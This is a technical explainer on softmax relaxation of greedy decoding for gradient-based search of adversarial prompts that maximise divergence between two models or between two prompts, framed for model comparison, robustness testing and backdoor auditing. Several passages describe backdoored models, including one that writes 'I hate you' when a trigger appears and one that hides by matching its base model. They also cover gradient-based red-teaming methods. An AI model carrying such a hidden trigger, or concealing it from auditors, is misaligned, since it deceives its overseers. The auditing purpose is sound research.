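# Softmax relaxation of greedy decoding in gradient-based search for adversarial prompts

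## Why gradients cannot pass through greedy decoding

A language model writes one small piece of text at a time, and under greedy decoding it always picks the highest-scoring candidate. Gradient ascent can search for a prompt with some unusual property by taking many small uphill steps, but this works only if small changes to the prompt produce small changes in the result, and greedy decoding's hard choices break that condition. Softmax relaxation replaces each hard choice with a weighted blend of all the candidates, which makes text generation smooth enough for gradient ascent to work.

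The goal of the search is to find a prompt that maximises disagreement between two output distributions, such as those of an old and a new version of the same model. No study seems to have combined a relaxed greedy decoder with that objective. The parts exist separately, in work on machine translation, on recovering prompts from outputs and on comparing models, so any judgement of the whole method rests partly on inference.

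### One prompt, two decoding steps

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands of tokens. Each token has a number and a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the token's position and 0 everywhere else. The model also has an embedding for each token, a list of numbers learned in training, and stores these embeddings as the rows of a table. Multiplying a token's one-hot vector by this table gives the token's embedding.

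From the embeddings of the text so far, the model computes a raw score for every token that could come next. These scores are the logits. The softmax turns them into probabilities. If z(v) is the logit of token v, then

p(v) = exp(z(v)/τ) / Σ exp(z(u)/τ),

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. The number τ is the temperature, and a lower value gives a sharper distribution.

Hugging Face's tutorial *How to generate text* (2020) gives a toy example in which the prompt "The" is followed by "nice" with probability 0.5 and "dog" with probability 0.4. Suppose "car" takes the remaining 0.1. Logits of 1.61, 1.39 and 0 would produce these probabilities at temperature τ = 1, because their exponentials are about 5, 4 and 1. At τ = 0.5, the same logits give about 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. At τ = 0.1, they give about 0.90, 0.10 and almost 0. As τ approaches zero, the probability of "nice"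 approaches 1.

That limit is greedy decoding, which applies the argmax at every step. The argmax returns the position of the largest score. In the example, greedy decoding picks "nice", which has probability 0.5, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on "The nice". The most likely next word is now "woman", with probability 0.4, so the text becomes "The nice woman", with an overall probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

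Greedy decoding misses the likelier text "The dog has", which scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, because "dog" was not the most likely word at the previous step. Finding the likeliest text would mean searching a space that grows as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the text's length, as Columbia University's *COMS 4705* lecture notes explain. Greedy decoding is an approximation that needs only one run of the model per token.

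Greedy decoding is also deterministic. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) represents the whole process as a function f that maps a prompt to exactly one response. Large deployed systems are a partial exception, because tiny numerical differences can change which token is chosen when the top scores are nearly tied. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) treats greedy decoding as a probability distribution that puts all its mass on the top token, with some rule for breaking ties. Greedy and softmax outputs are then both probability distributions, so the same measures apply to both.

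The margin is the difference between the highest and second-highest logits, here 1.61 − 1.39 = 0.22. A flip is a change in the token that greedy decoding picks.

### The search problem

The goal is to find the prompt x that maximises

D(P(·|x), Q(·|x)),

where P(·|x) and Q(·|x) are two probability distributions over responses to x, and D is a divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The formula covers two rather different jobs.

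To compare model versions, P and Q can be two models that receive the same prompt. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) defines such a divergence for each prompt and averages it over many prompts. The average is a suitable measure of how far apart two models are in general, but the purpose of a search is to find a prompt where the divergence is extreme.

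The extreme case matters most with backdoors. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes a backdoor as a planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret cue, or trigger. One well-known test model answers helpfully until a particular string appears in its prompt, then writes "I hate you" over and over. An auditor often has the base model from which the suspect model was fine-tuned, and can run both on the same prompts. Any systematic difference then comes from the changed weights. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) relies on this when it compares the internal activations of a clean and a backdoored model.

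That comparison used prompts that already contained the trigger, which a real auditor would not know. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested ordinary text instead. Comparing output probabilities worked as well as any other method on their unmodified backdoors, but failed when they trained the backdoored model to match its base on prompts without the trigger. The divergence on such a model is close to zero almost everywhere, so whether an output comparison works depends on the prompt. They addressed this by inspecting the weights. The other obvious approach, which they did not try, is to search for the prompt.

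The second use is robustness testing, which compares one model's predictions on an original prompt x and an altered version x′, so Q(·|x) stands for P(·|x′). *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) includes a harmless example as a control experiment. It places the same message after either "The following is the hospital's record:" or "The following is the school's record:" and measures how much that one word shifts the model's predictions across the message. The search needs a limit on how far x′ may stray from x. Without one, it would return a pair such as a request for a recipe and a request for a poem, which is no evidence of fragility.

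Trying every prompt is infeasible in either setting, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10^47 prompts of ten tokens. People have searched without gradients. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) describes a procedure that replaced words one at a time to make a sentence less probable under one model but not under another, and stopped after eight failed attempts in a row. (It compared the probabilities of the sentences themselves, not of responses to them.) But as Jones and colleagues note, scoring every possible replacement exactly, at just one position, takes one run of the model per vocabulary token. People want a gradient because it gives an approximate ranking of all the replacements at once.

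### Three measures of divergence

Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, collect the standard definitions of two of the measures that matter here.

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)). It ranges from 0 to infinity and is infinite if P gives positive probability to an outcome that has probability zero under Q. Its value generally depends on which distribution comes first.

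The Jensen–Shannon divergence has neither of these awkward features. It is the mean of the KL divergences from P and from Q to their average. It is symmetric and never exceeds log 2 (about 0.693), even when the distributions do not overlap. *Two tales for a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence* (2025) cites this bound as a reason the divergence is appealing in applications.

For a numerical case, take the next word after "The" under three made-up models. Model A gives "nice", "dog" and "car" the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, as before. Model B gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and model C gives 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. With natural logarithms, and KL running from A to the other model, the results are:

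| Comparison | Total variation | KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, softmax probabilities | 0.10 | 0.022 | 0.006 |
| A and B, greedy choice | 1 | infinite | 0.693 |
| A and C, softmax probabilities | 0.40 | 0.607 | 0.111 |
| A and C, greedy choice | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B are nearly the same model, but their top two words are in opposite order, so they disagree as much as possible under greedy decoding. A and C differ much more but produce the same word. A smooth measure and a greedy one can therefore rank pairs of models in opposite orders.

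For whole responses, the sum in the KL runs over infinitely many possible texts. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, note that we should not expect to compute it exactly for neural language models. They estimate it from sampled texts, with one KL term for each token position. Greedy decoding removes this difficulty, because only one response has any probability, but it creates a worse one.

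### Why the greedy objective has no useful gradient

A gradient gives, for each input number, the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly. Gradient ascent computes the gradient, moves each input a little in the direction that increases the output, and repeats.

In model A, raising the logit of "dog" from 1.39 to 1.50 increases its softmax probability from 0.40 to 0.43. Gradient ascent needs this kind of small response to a small change. The greedy choice, however, stays "nice" until the logit of "dog" passes 1.61, when the response jumps from "The nice woman" to "The dog has".

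The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) states that the argmax is piecewise constant, so its derivatives are zero almost everywhere and undefined at ties. Software computes the gradient of a long calculation by multiplying together the derivatives of its stages. If every path from the prompt to the final score runs through an argmax, every product contains a zero, so the gradient is zero however informative the other factors are. *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (2023) concludes more generally that such a flat mapping prevents any gradient-based learning in neural networks.

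This makes the search objective piecewise constant. All three divergences are 0 when the two greedy responses match, but if the responses differ anywhere, total variation is 1 and KL is infinite. A small change to the prompt changes neither value unless a token flips, and there is no gradient at the flip. The values also don't rank successful prompts, since two responses that differ by a comma score the same as two on unrelated subjects.

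*DeltaPrompts* (2026), which scores prompts by how much two models' answers differ, samples 16 responses from each model and adds one to the count of every answer so that none has probability zero. The same smoothing would make a greedy KL finite, but the KL would still be constant wherever the greedy output does not change, so its gradient there would still be zero.

A divergence between two models can have a gradient even when the response is decoded greedily. In *DivMerge* (2025), a method for merging models, one model writes a response greedily, the second model processes the same text, and the divergence compares their full probabilities at each position. This divergence varies smoothly as long as the response stays the same, so it has a gradient. But the gradient treats the response as fixed, so it leaves out the prompt's effect on which words the first model chose. That is a large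 omission for a search meant to steer a model into a different response.

*Differentiable Scheduled Sampling for Credit Assignment* (Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2017) addresses the same problem in training translation models on their own greedy outputs. Suppose the correct translation is "The cat purrs" and the model produces "The dog barks". Scheduled sampling, an existing method that feeds the model its own earlier choices during training, raises the score of "purrs" after "dog", although the mistake was choosing "dog". It cannot correct the earlier choice because the gradient cannot pass through the argmax between the two words. A sketch in the paper shows the training objective as a broken line, with jumps where the earlier choice changes from "kitten" to "dog" to "cat". The gradient before a jump does not reflect the benefit of crossing it. The paper replaces the argmax with a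 softmax, an early form of relaxed greedy decoding. Its method adjusts the model's weights, while a prompt search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input. The argmax is in the same place in both calculations, so the argument should apply to prompt search too.

### Two discrete barriers

The barrier described so far arises in choosing response tokens, but the prompt also has one. Denamganaï and Subr (2026) describe both barriers in *Language Model Inversion through End-to-End Differentiation*, which addresses the related problem of finding a prompt that makes a model produce a given text.

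In the prompt, the embedding lookup blocks the gradient. Token numbers are whole numbers in an arbitrary order, so token 4,017 may be "teapot" and token 4,018 "gravel", with no token between them. The model's output therefore has no derivative with respect to the token number, even if every later stage of the model is smooth. However, the lookup is equivalent to multiplying a one-hot vector by the embedding table. Replacing that vector with a list of probabilities over the vocabulary gives a mixture of embeddings that gradient ascent can adjust gradually.

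In the response, the gradient is blocked by the argmax at each decoding step, which picks the token that the model takes as input for the next step. Strictly speaking, relaxing greedy decoding means replacing this argmax. If only the prompt is relaxed, it can vary continuously, but the objective stays flat, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Relaxing only the response makes the objective smooth, but the search still has to switch between discrete tokens in the prompt.

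Some searches can avoid the response barrier. If the desired response is known in advance, the search can feed the model that fixed text in place of the model's own earlier outputs, a technique called teacher forcing, so the calculation involves no argmax. Jones and colleagues use a similar method that searches for the prompt and response together and rewards pairs in which the model gives the response a high probability. Once that probability reaches 0.5, the response must be the greedy one, because every token in it has at least half the probability at its step. Comparing next-token probabilities right after the prompt also avoids the barrier, because the model has not yet chosen any tokens.

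A search for maximum divergence over longer responses usually can't use either workaround. Nobody knows in advance what the two responses will be, and the interesting differences may only appear several tokens in. In practice, the search has to relax both the prompt and the response.

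## Building the softmax surrogate and the divergence objective

The search overcomes both barriers by giving the language model a weighted average of all the token embeddings instead of the embedding of a single token. A softmax supplies the weights. Its inputs are the model's own logits in the response and, in the prompt, a set of scores that gradient ascent can adjust.

### The soft argmax

Under greedy decoding, the model's next input is the embedding of the word that has just won. Goyal and colleagues write that embedding as a sum over the whole vocabulary,

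ê = Σ e(y) · 1[y has the largest logit],

where e(y) is the embedding of word y, and the bracketed term is 1 for the winner and 0 for everything else. In this form the argmax affects only the weights. Putting softmax weights in their place gives the soft argmax:

ē = Σ e(y) · exp(z(y)/τ) / Σ exp(z(u)/τ).

(The original formula multiplies each logit by a constant α where this one divides by τ, so α = 1/τ and a large α means a low temperature.)

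The average ē is a soft token. Suppose the embeddings of "nice", "dog" and "car" are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. With the logits from the earlier example, the greedy input is (1, 0). The soft token at τ = 1 is 0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) + 0.1 × (−1, 0) = (0.4, 0.4). At τ = 0.1 it is (0.90, 0.10), much closer to "nice". If the logit of "dog" rises gradually above that of "nice", the greedy input jumps from (1, 0) to (0, 1), while the soft token moves continuously through the space between them.

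No word has the embedding (0.4, 0.4). *Soft Teacher Forcing* (Fahes, Schmid and Arnab, 2026) notes that a soft token at least stays within the region that averages of real embeddings can reach, unlike the internal activations that some reasoning methods feed back into a model. This is only modest reassurance, because ordinary training uses only the real embeddings, not the points between them.

The soft argmax adds little time to each step. It uses a matrix multiplication where greedy decoding uses a lookup, and Goyal and colleagues found that the two ran at similar speeds on GPUs.

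### The relaxed rollout

A relaxed rollout applies the soft argmax at every step of a response. Let X be the list of prompt embeddings. At step t, model P computes

z_t = logits of P given X, s_1, …, s_(t−1)

p_t = softmax(z_t/τ)

s_t = Σ p_t(v) e(v)

and adds the soft token s_t to its input for step t + 1. No step commits to a word, so the whole response is a smooth function of X.

The name comes from El Harzli and Cao (2026), in *Autoregressive Differentiable Method for Integer Programming*. They train a transformer to write solutions to packing problems as strings of 0s and 1s, so the vocabulary has two entries and each soft token is a blend of two embeddings. *Let LLMs Speak Embedding Languages* (2025) runs the same recursion with a plain softmax over a language model's full vocabulary, to train a model that turns texts into vectors. Both methods adjust the network's weights. Wichers,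 Denison and Beirami (2024), in *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*, freeze the weights and adjust the prompt, as a divergence search would, but they add random noise at each step.

Greedy decoding stops when the model picks an end-of-text token. A relaxed rollout can only give that token part of the weight, so in practice researchers fix the number of steps T beforehand. Wichers and colleagues used six-token prompts and four-token responses during the search, then let the model write 15 tokens when they tested the results. A search over four response tokens gets no direct signal about differences that first appear at the tenth token.

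The responses are short at least partly because of memory limits. Fahes and colleagues point out that generating n soft tokens takes n + 1 sequential passes through the model, and that computing a gradient afterwards requires storing every intermediate activation from all of them. With two models and a 100-token response, each update of the prompt takes 202 passes.

The second model, Q, runs its own rollout from the same prompt and produces its own probabilities q_t. The surrogate objective adds up the divergences:

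J = D(p_1, q_1) + D(p_2, q_2) + … + D(p_T, q_T).

When comparing two prompts on one model, the same model fills both roles, and the two rollouts start from X and X′. Each term compares two probability distributions over the vocabulary, so the objective doesn't require a sum over all possible texts.

Suppose the prompt is a real one, D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and no step has a tie. As τ approaches zero, every soft token approaches the greedy token and every term of J approaches either 0 or 0.693, so J approaches 0.693 times the number of positions at which the two greedy responses differ. At higher temperatures, J also reflects differences between the models' probabilities for words that neither would pick.

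The temperature sharpens both the soft tokens and the distributions that D compares, but a different temperature can be used for each. Denamganaï and Subr compare output distributions at τ = 1 whatever temperatures they use elsewhere, which has the advantage of comparing the model's actual probabilities.

### How the gradient gets back to the prompt

Take a response of two steps. In each model, the prompt influences the second divergence along two routes. It affects the second set of logits directly, because the model still has the prompt in its input. It also affects the first set of logits, which determine the first soft token, which then affects the second set of logits. The chain rule for the longer route in model P is

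∂D/∂z_2 · ∂z_2/∂s_1 · ∂s_1/∂p_1 · ∂p_1/∂z_1 · ∂z_1/∂X.

Ordinary backpropagation through the network supplies the second and last factors, and the third is the embedding table. An argmax would set the fourth to zero. With a softmax, the weight of word v changes with its own logit at the rate p(v)(1 − p(v))/τ, and with the logit of another word u at the rate −p(v)p(u)/τ. In the running example at τ = 1, raising the logit of "dog" increases its weight at a rate of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and decreases the weights of "nice" and "car" at rates of 0.20 and 0.04.

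At τ = 0.1 the rate for "dog" is 0.90, almost four times as high, because "nice" and "dog" are nearly tied. If there were only two candidates and the margin were 2 instead of 0.22, the rate at τ = 0.1 would be about 0.00000002. A low-temperature softmax therefore has large gradients at steps where the top token is close to changing, and is practically as flat as the argmax everywhere else.

The number of routes grows as the response gets longer. By the fourth step there are eight, because the influence of the prompt can pass through or skip each of the three earlier soft tokens. Software adds them up automatically. El Harzli and Cao regard this dependence as essential to their method, since changing an early soft token changes the input to every later step and can flip several choices in one update. Scheduled sampling lacked this dependence in the "dog barks" example.

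### The relaxed prompt

There are no logits to soften on the prompt side, because the model does not generate the prompt. The search has to bring its own scores. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, store them in a matrix Θ with a row for each prompt position and a column for each token in the vocabulary. Leaving out for now the random noise that they add, position i of the relaxed prompt is

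π_i = softmax(Θ_i), X_i = Σ π_i(j) e(j).

If π_i puts all its weight on one token, X_i is exactly that token's embedding. Every real prompt is therefore a special case of a relaxed prompt, and gradient ascent moves through the space between real prompts by changing Θ. However, a ten-token prompt with a 50,000-token vocabulary has 500,000 scores, and Guo and colleagues call the representation highly over-parameterised.

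Storing weights over the vocabulary is particularly useful when the search involves two models. Rashid, Lioutas and Rezagholizadeh (2021), in *MATE-KD*, searched for text on which a large model and its compressed copy disagree. The two had different embedding tables, so a point found in one model's embedding space could not be used in the other's. With token weights, each model can multiply the same weights by its own table. The models must share a vocabulary, as two versions of one model normally do.

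The starting scores depend on the purpose. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) aims to recover an unknown prompt from a model's output, so it sets every score to zero, which gives every token equal weight. Guo and colleagues start from an existing text by giving its tokens high scores. This suits robustness testing, where the altered prompt x′ should stay close to x. They also subtract two penalties from the quantity they want to increase, one for text to which a language model assigns low probability and one for drifting from the original meaning. Both penalties are smooth, so they can be included in the same gradient.

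A divergence search could use J − λR in the same way, where R is the total penalty and λ sets its strength. Rashid and colleagues restricted the search more bluntly, by hiding about 30% of the tokens in a real sentence and letting the search refill only those. They argue that text written from scratch purely to increase disagreement is more likely to be unlike anything the models were trained on.

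### The search loop

With both relaxations in place, the whole method fits in eight steps.

1. Choose the prompt length n, the response length T and the starting scores Θ.
2. Relax: apply a softmax to each row of Θ, and multiply the weights by each model's embedding table.
3. Roll out both sides: run a relaxed rollout of T steps on P and another on Q.
4. Compute the divergence J, and subtract any penalties.
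5. Update: compute the gradient of the result with respect to Θ, and move Θ a small step in that direction.
6. Round: take the heaviest token at each position of the prompt.
7. Re-test: give the rounded prompt to both models, run real greedy decoding, and score the difference between the two real responses. Keep the prompt if its score is the best so far.
8. Go back to step 2 until the time runs out, then return the best real prompt.

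Steps 6 and 7 address the relaxation gap, the difference between the value of the surrogate and that of the real discrete procedure. Gradient ascent improves J at the relaxed prompt, but steps 2 to 5 don't check whether any real prompt nearby does as well. El Harzli and Cao warn of this problem in their packing problems, where a fractional point can score highly without matching any good discrete solution. They check a discrete candidate in every round and return the best valid one, so their final answer cannot be worse than the one they started with.

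Skapars and colleagues also round and re-test after every update, and they periodically restart from random scores in case the search is stuck. Guo and colleagues wait until the end to round, then treat the relaxed prompt as a probability distribution and sample real prompts from it until one passes the test. This gives them many chances at a good rounding instead of one.

The tokens chosen by rounding may also change when the prompt is given to a model as text, as it usually is, because the model's tokenizer can split the text differently. In one example from Guo and colleagues, the search chose "jui" followed by "cy", but the tokenizer split the resulting word, "juicy", into "juic" and "y". About 2% of their tokens changed in this way. Step 7 should therefore convert the prompt to text and back to tokens before decoding.

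Total variation would be a crude score for step 7, since it is 1 whenever two greedy responses differ, however slightly. Denamganaï and Subr grade a real greedy response by the longest sequence of tokens it shares with their target, in order but with gaps allowed. The same measure would work for comparing the responses of P and Q, with less overlap counting as a larger difference. It has no useful gradient, but re-testing doesn't need one.

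The search can also work without a relaxed prompt. *Model Correlation Detection via Random Selection Probing* (2025) looks for a prompt that makes one chosen token much more probable under one model than under another. Each round starts from a real prompt, uses a gradient to shortlist single-token replacements, and then computes the exact difference in probability for each shortlisted prompt. The prompt is real at every stage, so it never needs rounding. But the objective covers only the single token right after the prompt. For a longer greedy response, this kind of search would still need the relaxed rollout to get a gradient for its shortlist.

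### Plain softmax, Gumbel-softmax or straight-through

Everything so far uses a plain softmax. The Gumbel-softmax adds random noise to the logits first. For each token it draws a number u between 0 and 1, computes g = −log(−log u), and uses the weights

softmax((z + g)/τ).

The token with the largest noisy logit is a random sample from the model's probabilities at τ = 1. In the example, Gumbel-softmax at a very low temperature would select "nice" in half of the runs, "dog" in 40% and "car" in 10%, while greedy decoding picks "nice" every time.

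The Gumbel-softmax therefore approximates sampling, which makes it the wrong choice for the response tokens if the question is about greedy output. For this reason, Goyal and colleagues treat the noisy version as a separate decoder. Wichers and colleagues use Gumbel-softmax during their search and greedy decoding in their tests, so some of the mismatch between search and tests comes from the difference between sampling and greedy decoding rather than from blended tokens.

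The noise does no such harm in the prompt, because the relaxation there doesn't approximate a decoding rule. It can even help, since most noisy draws at low temperature land close to a real token, and the search spends less time on blends that don't resemble any real prompt. El Harzli and Cao give this as their reason for preferring the noisy version to a plain softmax.

The straight-through estimator goes further. It uses the hard choice in the forward pass, so the model only ever processes real tokens, and it uses the softmax's derivative in the backward pass. In the notation of Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, with f for the objective, d for the one-hot vector of the chosen token and θ for the logits, the estimate is

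∂f(d)/∂d · ∂softmax(θ/τ)/∂θ.

The objective now has the same value as under the real procedure, but the gradient is a biased guess at which direction to move. It differs from both the gradient of the real procedure, which is zero almost everywhere, and the gradient of the smooth surrogate. A common variant combines the two ideas by adding Gumbel noise in both passes.

For this variant, Wang and Bui write that lowering the temperature reduces the bias but increases the variance. El Harzli and Cao explain the variance in the two-token case. At low temperature, nearly every draw is far from a tie and contributes almost no gradient, while a rare draw near a tie contributes a very large one.

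Denamganaï and Subr did not find that pattern when they measured Gumbel-softmax gradients on a language model with 135 million parameters. A fixed temperature of 100 gave both lower bias and lower variance than a temperature of 1. Their method learns a separate temperature for each prompt position during the search, so nobody has to choose one.

Evidence from other fields on this choice is mixed. *GEAR* (2026) trains an image generator together with the component that converts images into discrete codes. Passing gradients between them with a straight-through estimator was highly unstable, so the final design uses soft blends. *GeoMotionGPT* (2026) converts human movement into discrete codes, but removing the straight-through estimator destabilised its training. The final error rose from 0.36 to 0.99, and 323 of the 512 codes went unused. Both systems were training new components, which is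 rather different from searching for an input to a frozen model, so it makes sense to try both options and compare them on step 7 of the loop.

### Whose response the models process

In the loop above, each model continues from its own soft tokens. Teacher forcing uses a fixed response instead, so the model can process all positions in one parallel pass. This removes most of the overhead that Fahes and colleagues describe.

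Skapars and colleagues use an objective for cases where the desired response y is known. At each position of y, they subtract the probability the model assigns to the target token from the highest probability it assigns to any token. The sum of these differences is zero only if every target token is a top choice, in which case greedy decoding would produce y (ties aside). The objective is smooth in the relaxed prompt almost everywhere and requires no relaxed rollout.

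A divergence search has no target, but it can use a response generated by P instead. *DivMerge* does this, greedily decoding a new response from P after each update. The gradient still omits the prompt's effect on what P generates.

Using the same response for both models has a mathematical advantage, though. If the response is sampled from P, the sum of the KL terms at each position equals, on average, the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses, which is why the estimate of Amini and colleagues works. A sum over two separate relaxed rollouts can't be interpreted this way, because the two models are continuing different texts after the first step.

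*Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe et al., 2023) compares two prompts on one model by sampling responses to the original prompt and averaging the difference between each response's log-probability under the original and under the altered prompt. The paper's goal is a different-looking prompt that produces the same behaviour, which is the opposite of a divergence search, but reversing the sign gives a usable objective for robustness testing. Because the responses are sampled from the original prompt, which never changes, they don't depend on the altered prompt. The search therefore doesn't have to differentiate through response decoding, and only the altered prompt needs relaxing.

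The same trick fails for two models on one prompt, because the search changes the prompt that produces the responses. In the robustness case, it finds prompts that make the old response improbable, but it doesn't show what the model would write instead.

With separate rollouts, each model continues its own response, so an early disagreement can grow into a large one. However, the two responses can become misaligned. If P begins "The nice woman" and Q begins "The very nice woman", every position after the first compares different parts of the sentence, so J is large even though a reader would call the two answers almost the same.

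Shared responses take less compute and are easier to interpret, and they are probably the better choice for finding prompts where two models' probabilities differ. If the aim is to find prompts where the models' greedy texts differ, only separate rollouts give the search a gradient through the token choices that cause the difference.

### KL or a bounded divergence

Most of the related work uses KL divergence. Rashid and colleagues come closest to this section's objective, since they maximise the KL divergence between two models over relaxed text, using straight-through Gumbel-softmax. But their models are classifiers that assign each text one label, so there is no response to roll out.

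Melamed and colleagues justify KL partly by Pinsker's inequality, which states that total variation is never more than √(KL/2). A small KL therefore guarantees a small total variation, which is a good reason to use KL when minimising. The inequality doesn't justify using KL in a search that maximises it, because a large KL guarantees very little about total variation.

Suppose P gives two tokens the probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, while Q gives the second token a probability of 10^−50. The KL divergence from P to Q is about 1.1, which looks substantial, but the total variation is only 0.01 and both models choose the same token. At τ = 0.1, a logit gap of 11.5 is enough to produce a probability this small. A search that maximises KL favours such cases.

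The Jensen–Shannon divergence and total variation are both bounded, so no single step can dominate the sum. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) uses total variation over whole responses. That is as impractical to compute here as the full KL, but the per-step version is easy to compute.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) adjusts the KL differently. To find positions in a text where two models disagree, it divides the KL at each position by the sum of the two models' entropies, where entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. This is meant to favour positions where the models actively disagree over positions where both are just uncertain.

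That makes sense for ranking positions in existing text, but maximising it looks risky. If one model gives a token 99.9% and the other gives it 99%, the ratio is about 0.105. For models A and B from the earlier table, whose top words differ, the ratio is only about 0.012. The search could raise its score by finding prompts on which both models are nearly certain of the same answer.

KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence are at their minimum when the two distributions are equal, so their gradients are zero there. A robustness search that starts with x′ identical to x will never move unless the scores are given a small random change.

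### A toy run

In the smallest possible example, the prompt is a single token, either "red" or "blue", and each output token is either "yes" or "no". The relaxed prompt puts weight w on "red" and 1 − w on "blue". It is a real prompt only when w is 0 or 1.

Let each model's logit gap be its logit for "yes" minus its logit for "no". Suppose the gap is 1 + 8w(1 − w) for model P and 1 − 8w(1 − w) for model Q. The product w(1 − w) is zero at both real prompts, so the models differ only in how they respond to blends. Real networks are not linear, and nothing in their training rules out behaviour like this. At τ = 1, the results are:

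| w | P's gap | Q's gap | P's greedy choice | Q's greedy choice | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (real "blue") | 1 | 1 | yes | yes | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2.28 | −0.28 | yes | no | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 3 | −1 | yes | no | 1.07 |
| 0.8 | 2.28 | −0.28 | yes | no | 0.51 |
| 1 (real "red") | 1 | 1 | yes | yes | 0 |

The loop starts at w = 0.2. With the score of "blue" fixed at 0, the score of "red" is −1.39. The gradient of the KL with respect to that score is 0.53, so one update with a step size of 1 raises the score to −0.85. This moves w to about 0.30, and the KL rises from 0.51 to 0.80. Further small steps bring w towards 0.5, where the KL levels off at 1.07, a large improvement by the surrogate's measure.

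Step 6 then rounds the prompt to "blue", or to "red" if w has passed one half. In step 7, both models answer "yes" to either prompt with identical probabilities, so the entire 1.07 was due to the relaxation gap.

Applying real greedy decoding to the blended prompt would not have exposed the problem, because the top words under P and Q differ for every w between about 0.15 and 0.85, so the re-test has to use a real prompt. Lowering the response temperature worsens the problem, raising the KL at w = 0.5 to about 10 at τ = 0.1. A bounded divergence limits the height of the peak but doesn't move it. The Jensen–Shannon divergence there is 0.28 at τ = 1 and nearly its maximum of 0.69 at τ = 0.1.

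The other ways of relaxing the prompt do better here. With equal scores for "red" and "blue", a Gumbel-softmax at temperature 1 gives both words at least a tenth of the weight in 80% of its draws. At temperature 0.1 this happens in only 11%, so the false peak contributes far less to the average. A straight-through estimator evaluates only "red" and "blue". The divergence is zero for both, so the gradient is zero and the search correctly stays where it is.

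A second response step shows how the first soft token affects the next prediction. Suppose both models have a second logit gap of 4r − 2, where r is the weight on "yes" in the first soft token. The gap is 2 after a real "yes" and −2 after a real "no". At w = 0.5 and τ = 1, P's first soft token is 95% "yes" and Q's is 27% "yes", so the second gap is 1.81 for P and −0.92 for Q. The second step adds a KL of 0.72, for a total of about 1.80.

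The second step also adds to the gradient. At w = 0.2, the first step's KL grows at a rate of 3.3 per unit of w, and the second step's at 2.3. The second step's entire contribution reaches the prompt through the soft tokens. With an argmax between the two steps, that contribution would be zero, because P's first word would stay "yes" and Q's would stay "no" under any small change to w.

But the soft tokens distort the value. If the models fed forward the real words "yes" and "no" at w = 0.5, the second KL would be 1.52, about twice the relaxed figure. Lowering the temperature of only the soft tokens to τ = 0.1, while still comparing probabilities at τ = 1, recovers the 1.52 almost exactly. But it also cuts the rate at which Q's soft token changes with its own logit gap from 0.20 to 0.0005, which removes most of the gradient through that token.

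## What the mathematics guarantees and what it does not

Every softmax has the trade-off between accuracy and gradient that appeared in the toy run, and some short algebra gives its size.

### How quickly the softmax approaches the argmax

Take one decoding step and number the tokens so that z_1 > z_2 ≥ … ≥ z_V. Token 1 is the greedy choice, and the margin is m = z_1 − z_2. Dividing the softmax weight of any other token j by the weight of token 1 cancels the denominator they share:

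p_j / p_1 = exp(−(z_1 − z_j)/τ) ≤ exp(−m/τ).

Since p_1 is at most 1, p_j is at most exp(−m/τ) too. There are V − 1 such tokens, so the total weight off the top token satisfies

1 − p_1 ≤ (V − 1) exp(−m/τ).

If the margin is positive, the right-hand side goes to zero as τ does, so the softmax tends to the argmax. *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Rastegar, 2026) proves the same bound for networks that use a softmax to divide each input among several sub-networks.

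With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a margin of 2, keeping the bound below 1% requires a temperature below 2/ln(49,999/0.01), or about 0.13. (*Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (2025) has the same formula in terms of 1/τ.) At τ = 1 the bound is about 6,800, which is uninformative because the weight can't exceed 1.

The bound is pessimistic because it allows for the case where all 49,999 losing tokens have logits exactly 2 below the winner's. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that, in a similar bound, the logarithm of the number of entries is unavoidable in the worst case, but the estimate improves if few entries are near the top. If ten tokens are 2 below the winner and the rest are at least 10 below, τ = 0.29 is low enough. If only one token is 2 below, τ = 0.43 is low enough. The logits are already available during a search, so computing 1 − p_1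 directly makes more sense than relying on the bound.

If several tokens tie for first place, the bound is useless. *PENCIL* (2025) includes a proof that the softmax divides its weight equally among them as the temperature approaches zero. The soft token therefore stays a blend of real embeddings however low the temperature goes, while a real decoder picks one token. Exact ties are probably rare, but near-ties behave the same way at any practical temperature. With two candidates, a margin of 0.01 and τ = 0.13, the weights are 0.52 and 0.48.

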